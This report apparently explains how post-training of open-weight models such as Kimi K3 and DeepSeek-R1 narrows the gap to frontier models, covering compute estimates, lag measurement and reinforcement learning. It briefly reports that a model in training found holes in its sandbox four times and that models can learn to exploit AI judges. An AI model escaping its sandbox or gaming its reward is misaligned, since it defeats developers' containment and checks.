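# Can fine-tuning an existing AI model overtake the frontier? Post-training, base-model scale and the gap between Chinese and Western models

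## The question, and how a language model is made

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further. The question is whether a developer who starts behind can use it to overtake the frontier, meaning the most capable models publicly available at a given date. In November 2026 the American company Cognition fine-tuned Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot that anyone can download. The fine-tuned model scored 41.3 on a hard coding test, compared with 47.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

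Those figures come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which announced the resulting model. Cognition also wrote the test, FrontierCode 2.0, so the exact margin deserves some caution. But the gain is large compared with that of Moonshot's own update of the same model, Kimi K3.1, which scored 19.9. The implications for catching up depend on how much of SWE-2.1 Cognition made and how much it received ready-made from Moonshot.

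### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a program that uses them to assign probabilities to what comes next in a text. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases include the weights but not the training data or the full code. An outsider can therefore change such a model's behaviour at modest cost, but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

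Pretraining produces the first usable weights. The developer splits a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, was pretrained on about 15.1 trillion tokens.

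Developers usually change the mix of text during pretraining. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, describes 6.3 trillion tokens of broad text followed by 4.2 trillion with more mathematics and code. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes successive stages of 6.4 trillion, 1.4 trillion, 0.22 trillion and 0.14 trillion tokens, with the planned share of English rising from 73% to 90%. A.X K2's developers also included examples of instructions and answers in pretraining, which makes it less distinct from the later stages of training.

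The result is a base model. It contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably do anything else. If someone types in a question, the model may produce an answer or more questions in the same style.

Continued pretraining, which many developers call mid-training, keeps the pretraining objective but uses different text, usually weighted towards one field. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes how the company used it for a smaller coding model. Cognition started with Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. To choose the text, it tested several mixtures and measured how many tokens each needed to match the loss of a baseline mixture. It settled on a few trillion tokens of scientific articles, blogs, code and other sources, and saved the scarcest and best material for last. It then trained the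 model with reinforcement learning. Over the two stages, the score rose from 3.2% to 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0 and from 0.9% to 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. These scores don't show how much each stage contributed.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, each pairing a request with a good response. The model learns to predict the response token by token, much as it learned to predict web pages during pretraining. The data sets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. The resulting model answers requests, keeps to a format and can call tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with a short stage of supervised fine-tuning between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

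In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a task, an environment to work in and a way of scoring the outcome, such as a set of software tests, but no example answer to copy. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the training algorithm weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, with a pass worth 1 and a failure worth 0, the average is 0.25. The algorithm then makes the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Tasks therefore have to be difficult enough that some attempts fail but easy enough that others succeed.

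Most of the work goes into preparing the tasks. Cognition credits most of SWE-2 Flash's improvement in this stage to better and more varied tasks, which followed an audit of their instructions, environments and scoring programs. The environments must also contain the model. While training SWE-2.1, Cognition tested whether the model could break out of its sandbox, and it found new holes four times, even after the company had searched for them.

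"Post-training" covers everything after pretraining that shapes what the model does, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Companies often call whatever model they started from their "base", but strictly speaking, a base model has only been pretrained. The Kimi K3 that Cognition downloaded was not a base model in this sense, because Moonshot had already trained it with extensive reinforcement learning for coding, as Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) acknowledges. Cognition's gains therefore came on top of both Moonshot's pretraining and its post-training.

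### How much computing a training run takes

A rule of thumb gives the scale of a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The six in the formula is there because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the model takes about four, because the algorithm has to trace the error back through each layer and also compute the change for each weight.

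Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, for example, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens (Bai et al., 2025). The rule uses only the active parameters, so the estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1 trillion parameters would make the estimate about thirty times too high.

The reason is a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every weight is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into separate blocks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The others do no arithmetic for that token, in either the prediction or the correction. All the experts are trained over a whole run, but on different tokens. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of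 which 104 billion are active for each token, and its router picks 16 of 896 experts at a time. Nearly 4% of the parameters are active, a larger share than 16 in 896, because some parts of the network run for every token.

The two LLM-jp-4 models can be compared directly because both were trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens. One is a dense model with 8.59 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture of experts with 32.14 billion, of which 3.83 billion are active. The rule gives about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the dense model and about 2.4 × 10²³ for the mixture, so the mixture took less than half the computing despite having nearly four times the parameters. It needs more memory, though, because all the experts have to be loaded whether or not the router picks them.

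The rule also shows why further training attracts companies that could never afford to pretrain a model of their own. Inkling-Small has 12 billion active parameters. If Cognition's "few trillion" tokens were three trillion, the continued pretraining took roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fourteenth of what Kimi K2's pretraining took. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute, and the rule is a poor guide to how much, because the amount can't be calculated from the size of a data set. The model must first write out its attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and a single attempt at a long programming task can run for hours.

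### Four routes to a stronger model

Kimi K3 went through three kinds of development in about four months. Moonshot published it in July 2026 as a new base with new post-training, which is the expensive option. Processing each token takes more than three times as much arithmetic as in Kimi K2, because K3 uses 104 billion active parameters, up from 32 billion. Moonshot also reports that design changes and better data made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient, so the improvement over K2 was larger than the extra computing alone would have produced.

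In September Cognition trained the downloaded weights further and released SWE-2, and in November it did so again for SWE-2.1. Any outsider with the tasks, the engineers and enough chips can do the same. The gains from the two rounds differed greatly. SWE-2 raised Kimi K3's score on FrontierCode 1.1, an earlier version of Cognition's test, from 44.2% to 50.0%. On the harder version, SWE-2.1 scored 41.3, up from SWE-2's 24.1, though both started from the same model. Cognition had also improved an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7, in July. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, argue that such gains on an already post-trained model "challenge the idea of a 'post-training ceiling'". The gains do show that Moonshot had stopped well short of any ceiling for coding, but these runs cannot establish where a ceiling might lie.

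In October, between Cognition's two releases, Moonshot updated its own model, Kimi K3. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the result as a version of Kimi K3 that used substantially more computing for post-training, through reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once. A laboratory that improves its own older model has advantages over an outsider because it still has the original data, the intermediate copies of the weights and the people who know what went wrong the first time.

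The two companies started from the same 2.8-trillion-parameter base model and produced models with different strengths. In Cognition's figures, SWE-2.1 beats Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode 2.0, 41.3 to 19.9, but loses to it on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 50.0 to 59.7. This is decent evidence that post-training does much to determine which tasks a model is good at. It is not evidence that the base matters little, because both models had the same one.

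The remaining route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's answers. The developer needs access to the rival's paid service, but not to anyone else's weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks a large part of the open models' ability to keep pace probably comes from constant distillation of the strongest closed models. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher. A developer can easily combine distillation with the other routes, for example by pretraining a new base model and using a rival's answers in post-training. An announcement that attributes a model's success to one of the four routes may therefore omit another.

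### What counts as overtaking

The weakest claim is that a model wins on one kind of task. On the day of its release, SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%. On Terminal-Bench 4, a later test in the same series, it scored 27.3%, while the two American models scored 55.8% and 57.9%. It is hard to tell which model is ahead on a test when they all score close to full marks. SWE-2's win was still real, and a customer whose work resembles the older test might reasonably care only about that result.

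A stronger claim is that a model leads on a broad measure when it is released. The usual measure is an index that averages many tests, such as the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 scored 57 on it, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro then passed GPT-6 Astra on the same index. That put Moonshot ahead of one of OpenAI's leading models, which is much more than winning a single coding test. But passing one strong rival doesn't make K3.1 Pro the best model overall, and the lead Franzen expected it to take was among open-weight models. Lambert distrusts such averages because a good overall score can hide one test on which a model does dramatically worse.

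Hardest of all is to keep the lead once rivals have made their next releases. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* recalls how Mixtral 8x7B, an open model of December 2023, seemed to bring GPT-4's level within reach, only for OpenAI to pull away with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Cognition's own record in the autumn of 2026 has the same shape at a faster tempo. In September SWE-2 stood within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1. By late October Claude Opus 5.5 had taken the top score on that test to 54.6%, and on the harder test that Cognition introduced with Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) it led SWE-2 by 45.5% to 23.9%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, both American and closed, also lost around 20 points in the move to the harder test, so the fall was no special weakness of fine-tuned models. Four weeks later SWE-2.1 had cut the gap to six points. (Opus 5.5's own score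 differs by almost two points between Cognition's October and November figures, which gives some idea of how finely to read a gap of six.)

A developer can therefore overtake the frontier on one task in September, be far behind in October and be close again in November, and every announcement can be accurate when it is made.

### Chinese against American, open against closed

Cognition's case appears to involve two separate comparisons, one between a Chinese model and American ones and the other between open and closed models. How Chinese companies fare against American ones depends on chips, money, data and talent. Those factors also affect the gap between open and closed models, but that gap depends too on whether companies choose to release their weights. Alibaba, for example, lets customers use Qwen3-Max but not download it. If more Chinese companies did the same, open models would fall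 further behind closed ones even if every Chinese laboratory remained as capable as before.

The two comparisons overlap because of who currently publishes weights. Lambert noted in February 2026 that all the open models under discussion over the previous year had come from China, whereas earlier they had almost always been Meta's Llama models. So in 2023, comparing open with closed models mostly meant comparing one American company's models with another's. The open models from American companies have lately been weaker, at least at coding. On FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition measured 6.2% for Muse Spark Open and 2.9% for Beam 1.0, against 19.3% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 14.2% for GLM 5.3 Flash, both Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones since January 2026 at four months. That figure applies to China only to the extent that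 the best open models are Chinese and the best Chinese models are open.

Fine-tuning makes the labels even harder to apply. An American company built SWE-2.1 on a Chinese base model, so an analyst could reasonably count it as either American or Chinese. SWE-2 Flash has an American base, Inkling-Small, and American post-training. Inkling-Small is open, but Cognition has withheld the weights of SWE-2 Flash because it fears they could be misused in cyberattacks, and it plans to share them only with trusted partners. A count of open models would therefore include Inkling-Small but not the much stronger model that Cognition made from it.

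## How a gap between models is measured in months

A follower's lag is the time between the first release of a model at some level of capability and the day the follower reaches that level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it as D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high as the follower.

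Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. The first proprietary model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 52 days after that date, on 23 October, and published its weights 64 days after it, on 4 November. Raschka uses the date the weights were released, so the model's "lag at release" is 64 days. The 52-day figure is more relevant to customers who only want to send questions to the model, but a company like Cognition, which needs the weights to train them further, had to wait 64 days.

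By 3 December, when Raschka published the comparison, the lag had grown to 93 days, although Kimi K3.1 Pro had not become any worse. The lag is counted from a fixed date, 1 September, so it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. It then drops and starts growing again.

This growth doesn't depend on what the leaders do next. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scores 368, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. The lag on 3 December would still have been 93 days without that release, because a lag measures how long ago the frontier passed the follower's level, not how far the frontier has moved since.

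Because of the sawtooth pattern, lags measured at release are also shorter than lags on an ordinary day. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind on the day it comes out. The lag then grows from two months to six before each new release, and averages four. Raschka's figures at release include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. An average over every day in the same period would be higher.

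### From many tests to one scale

The calculation needs a single score for each model, on a scale that keeps its meaning for years. Ordinary benchmarks don't provide this, because models released two years apart have often been tested on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop being able to distinguish between new models. Raschka chose the Progress Index over the better-known Intelligence Index because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the Intelligence Index from version to version. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate based on item response theory.

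Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used the simplest version to compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. Each model has one number for its ability and each task has one number for its difficulty. The chance *p* that the model solves the task is

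p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, *p* is one half. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are exp(ability − difficulty), so a fixed increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales ability to get convenient numbers, so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). A gap of G points therefore multiplies them by 10^(G/400).

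In May 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are about 14 to 1, so it should succeed about 93% of the time. The same arithmetic gives the other figures here:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | Claude Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
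|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of error of about 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap could be from about 420 to 500 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds.

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit a record of which models solved which tasks across 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A task is rated hard if only models that do well on other tasks can solve it. CAISI gives five fields equal weight so that a field with many tests doesn't dominate the result. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which is roughly eight months older, so it put the lag at eight months.

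The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula has one extra term, a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A steep slope means that a small increase in capability produces a large increase in score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. That is enough because some of the same models took different tests. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one. If a third model took both, its two scores indicate how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to put the old and new models on the same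 scale. The index relies on many such links.

The units are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its capability.

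Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can move the scores of models that haven't changed. In the data behind Epoch's estimate for January to May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, a gap of just under 8 points. In the data of 1 September, they scored 161.71 and 151.00, a gap of almost 11. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

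The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. They found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This matters for fine-tuning because a developer who trains an open model intensively on code, as Cognition did, could close most of the gap in coding while barely changing the model's lag on a general index.

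### Why a percentage gap is not a length of time

Leaderboards usually show percentages, but the same percentage-point gain can represent different amounts of progress on different benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. The frontier has recently gained about 14 ECI points a year, so the same 60-percentage-point gain corresponds to about two and a half years of progress on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

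A percentage point also represents more progress near the top of a test than in the middle. With ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 60% takes about 2 ECI points, or seven weeks at the recent pace, while going from 85% to 95% takes nearly 6 ECI points, or five months. High scores compress the gap in CAISI's comparison too. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by only six percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a science test on which both score at least 90%, but by 34 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private.

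*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes the objection further, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. If so, "31 points behind" has no fixed meaning, even on a carefully built index.

The objection affects a lag much less, because a lag depends only on the order of the scores. If Artificial Analysis doubled the length of the upper half of its scale, Claude Fable 5.1 would still be the first proprietary model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's level, and the lag would still be 64 days. Converting points into months with a growth rate is more vulnerable to the objection, because it requires the points to be evenly spaced.

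The choice of tests can change how models rank, though, and therefore the lag. For example, the lag of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, varies across three measures. It matched GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, which puts it 3.4 months behind by yaroslavvb's calculation. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. In the September ECI scores, the first model to reach its level was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The longest of these lags is about twice the shortest.

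### How eight points became four months

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points below the best closed one from 1 January to 28 May 2026. At 14 points a year, the rate Epoch estimated for the period since the first reasoning models, gaining 8 points would take just under seven months, but Epoch reports an average lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's definition of catching up. Because every ECI score is uncertain, Epoch refits the index to random samples of its benchmark results, in which some results repeat and others are left out. It counts an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older frontier model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, even if its best estimate is lower. Epoch measures the lag from the last day when the frontier model was one that the open model had plausibly caught up with.

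Kimi K2.6 shows how much this matters. Its score on 28 May was 151.60. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, at 153.45. Counting from that date gives a lag of 191 days, or just over six months. But Gemini 3 Pro was less than 2 points ahead, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which followed in December, was less than 3. If Kimi K2.6 beat each of them in at least 5% of samples but did not beat GPT-5.3 Codex that often, the lag would run from 4 February, the day before GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead. It would then be 113 days, or under four months.

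If an open model must score strictly higher to count as having caught up, Epoch AI's average gap rises from four months to six. Rounding could account for much of the remaining month, and so could the calculation's assumption that the frontier advances at a steady rate, when it actually moves in uneven steps.

Six months seems the better answer to when the frontier passed the open models' level. Four months is closer to a lower estimate, because it comes from resolving every doubtful comparison in the follower's favor. The 5% rule also tends to produce a shorter lag when the data are noisier, because the weaker model then wins more of the samples.

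The rule also explains much of the apparent conflict between Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.24 in the September data. GPT-5, the first model to reach that level, came out 260 days before V4 Pro, so the simple method gives a gap of eight and a half months, close to CAISI's figure. Epoch also tracked the best open model on each day, which on its index was Kimi K2.6 rather than V4 Pro.

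### Looking back and looking forward

An analyst can also measure the lag on each benchmark separately. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* sets thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, on each of 17 benchmarks. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025. That is a lag of 4.3 months, which matches Raschka's 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

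This method has its own bias, which could make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to cross a threshold is more likely than most to have had a lucky result, and because testers usually run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to cross early.

The 4.3 months could describe the gap in September 2024 or in January 2025. A backward-looking lag describes the gap at the later date, measuring how long ago the leaders were at the level of that day's best follower. A forward-looking lag describes the gap at the earlier date, measuring how long the followers took, or will take, to match that day's leader. People worried about how soon a new capability will spread usually want the forward-looking figure, but nobody can know it yet for today's best models. On 3 December no open model had matched Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368, so its forward-looking lag was at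 least 24 days. If the wait were as long as the one for Fable 5.1, an open model would match it around 12 January 2027, but a backward-looking lag of 64 days doesn't guarantee that.

Leaving out the models that have not yet been matched would make the problem worse. Of the closed models released in the autumn of 2026, only those matched quickly have a completed lag by December. Averaging their lags would make followers appear to be speeding up, even if they were not. *How far behind are open models* avoids this by assigning each lag to the date of the follower's release, which allows a fair comparison between the present and earlier years.

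All these calculations use public dates, and a model exists inside a laboratory before the public can use it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, almost four months later. On the September ECI scores, o3 was the first model to reach the level of DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2's lag is 229 days from o3's release and 346 days from its announcement. (The second figure assumes that the model OpenAI announced was as capable as the one it eventually released.)

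Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. Followers have unreleased models too, so the gap between laboratories could be shorter or longer than the public one, depending on which side holds its models back for longer. Release dates alone do not show which side that is.

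## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest early case of reinforcement learning (RL) bringing an existing base model close to the frontier. It matched o1-preview 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the base in December 2024, along with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model made from that base with ordinary post-training. R1 followed less than four weeks later, on 20 January 2025. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, V3 scores 133.1 ECI points, R1 139.7 and OpenAI's o1 142.7. R1's training therefore closed about 70% of the gap between o1 and V3, which was built on the same base as R1.

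### One step of training

R1's training used the group method, in which each answer gets an advantage: how far its score is above or below the average for its group. The answers in a group differ because the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, also divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's scores are. The advantage of answer *i*, with score *rᵢ*, is then

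Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the largest adjustment to the rarer outcome, which is a success on a hard problem or a failure on an easy one.

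The algorithm then looks for new weights that increase the average of ρᵢ × Aᵢ, where ρᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. This makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. To keep the model from changing too much at once, the algorithm stops rewarding increases in a good answer's ρᵢ above a set limit. It also subtracts a penalty if the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set the limit at 11. It also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over a full run.

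### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company first trained this base model with reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of good answers, and called the result R1-Zero. Simple rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use another AI model to judge the answers to these problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

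The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. It took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the run used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining the base model.

DeepSeek tested the model during training on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The share it solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, as it began to check its work and try other approaches. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Some of the gain therefore came from using more computation for each answer.

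The starting figure of 15.6% makes the gain look larger than it was for users, because a base model doesn't reliably try to answer the question. V3, the chat model, already solved 39.2% of the same problems. V3's training data also runs to July 2024, after the 2024 AIME took place, and Guo and colleagues concede that their filter could have missed paraphrased test problems. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after that date, compared with 43.2% for V3, so memorised problems can't explain most of the improvement.

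R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and then applied RL. It then returned to the base model again, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, many of them correct answers from the earlier RL model, and finished with another 1,700 steps of RL. Training on the readable examples at first made the model worse at math. It solved only 59.0% of the AIME problems after that stage, and the next round of RL brought it back to 74.0%. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, less than two points above R1-Zero. The extra stages improved everyday use far more. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general requests, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1.

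How close R1 came to o1 depended heavily on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot, programming | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics, where a program can check millions of answers with little computation. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate, and R1 still trailed o1 on Aider-Polyglot, a coding benchmark. Most of the gap also remained on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. RL on reasoning tasks can help a model recall a fact, but it can't supply one that was missing from the pretraining data.

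### New abilities or more reliable ones

One explanation of R1's success is that the base model could already solve many of these problems occasionally, and RL made it do so reliably. DeepSeek leans towards this explanation. The pretraining data contained a lot of worked reasoning, including answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted on the web, and Guo and colleagues think this enabled the base to "generate plausible solution candidates" for RL to select from. The alternative is that RL can create abilities that the base lacked. If the first explanation is right, the base limits how far a company can get by fine-tuning someone else's model.

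Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they collect a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers chosen at random are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

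RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems in one attempt, and RL raises that chance to 90% on 60 of the problems but cuts it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 60%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and questions about images. In one run they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

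| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning (RL), the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but it could solve about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19, all of which the base had also solved. The base could have guessed some answers, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and it had up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, and in five of the six clear cases the base had reasoned correctly in at least one solution. The same pattern appeared in code, where it's very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

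This is good evidence that these runs added few new abilities, but weaker evidence that RL destroys existing ones. Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms, and three of them kept pass@256 on the 821 problems level with the base model or slightly above it. The run in the table may also have trained for too long on too few problems. If every step used the stated batch of 128 problems, 450 steps went through the training set about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times.

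Even on the pessimistic reading, RL still had plenty of room to improve the model's first-attempt score. After 450 steps of RL, the model solved 28% of the problems on the first attempt, about two-fifths of the 69% that the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

Work from 2026 on small models mostly supports the view that RL makes existing abilities reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29, so RL had not created the ability to solve them. But the problems were easy, and the original model already got them right 23.5% of the time when it sampled a single answer.

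In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the places in an answer where RL makes a difference. They used a 4-billion-parameter base model whose single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with RL. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the RL model's first choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering over 90% of the gain from RL. Making the base model start with "Alright", the RL model's habitual first word, was enough to recover 35% of the gain.

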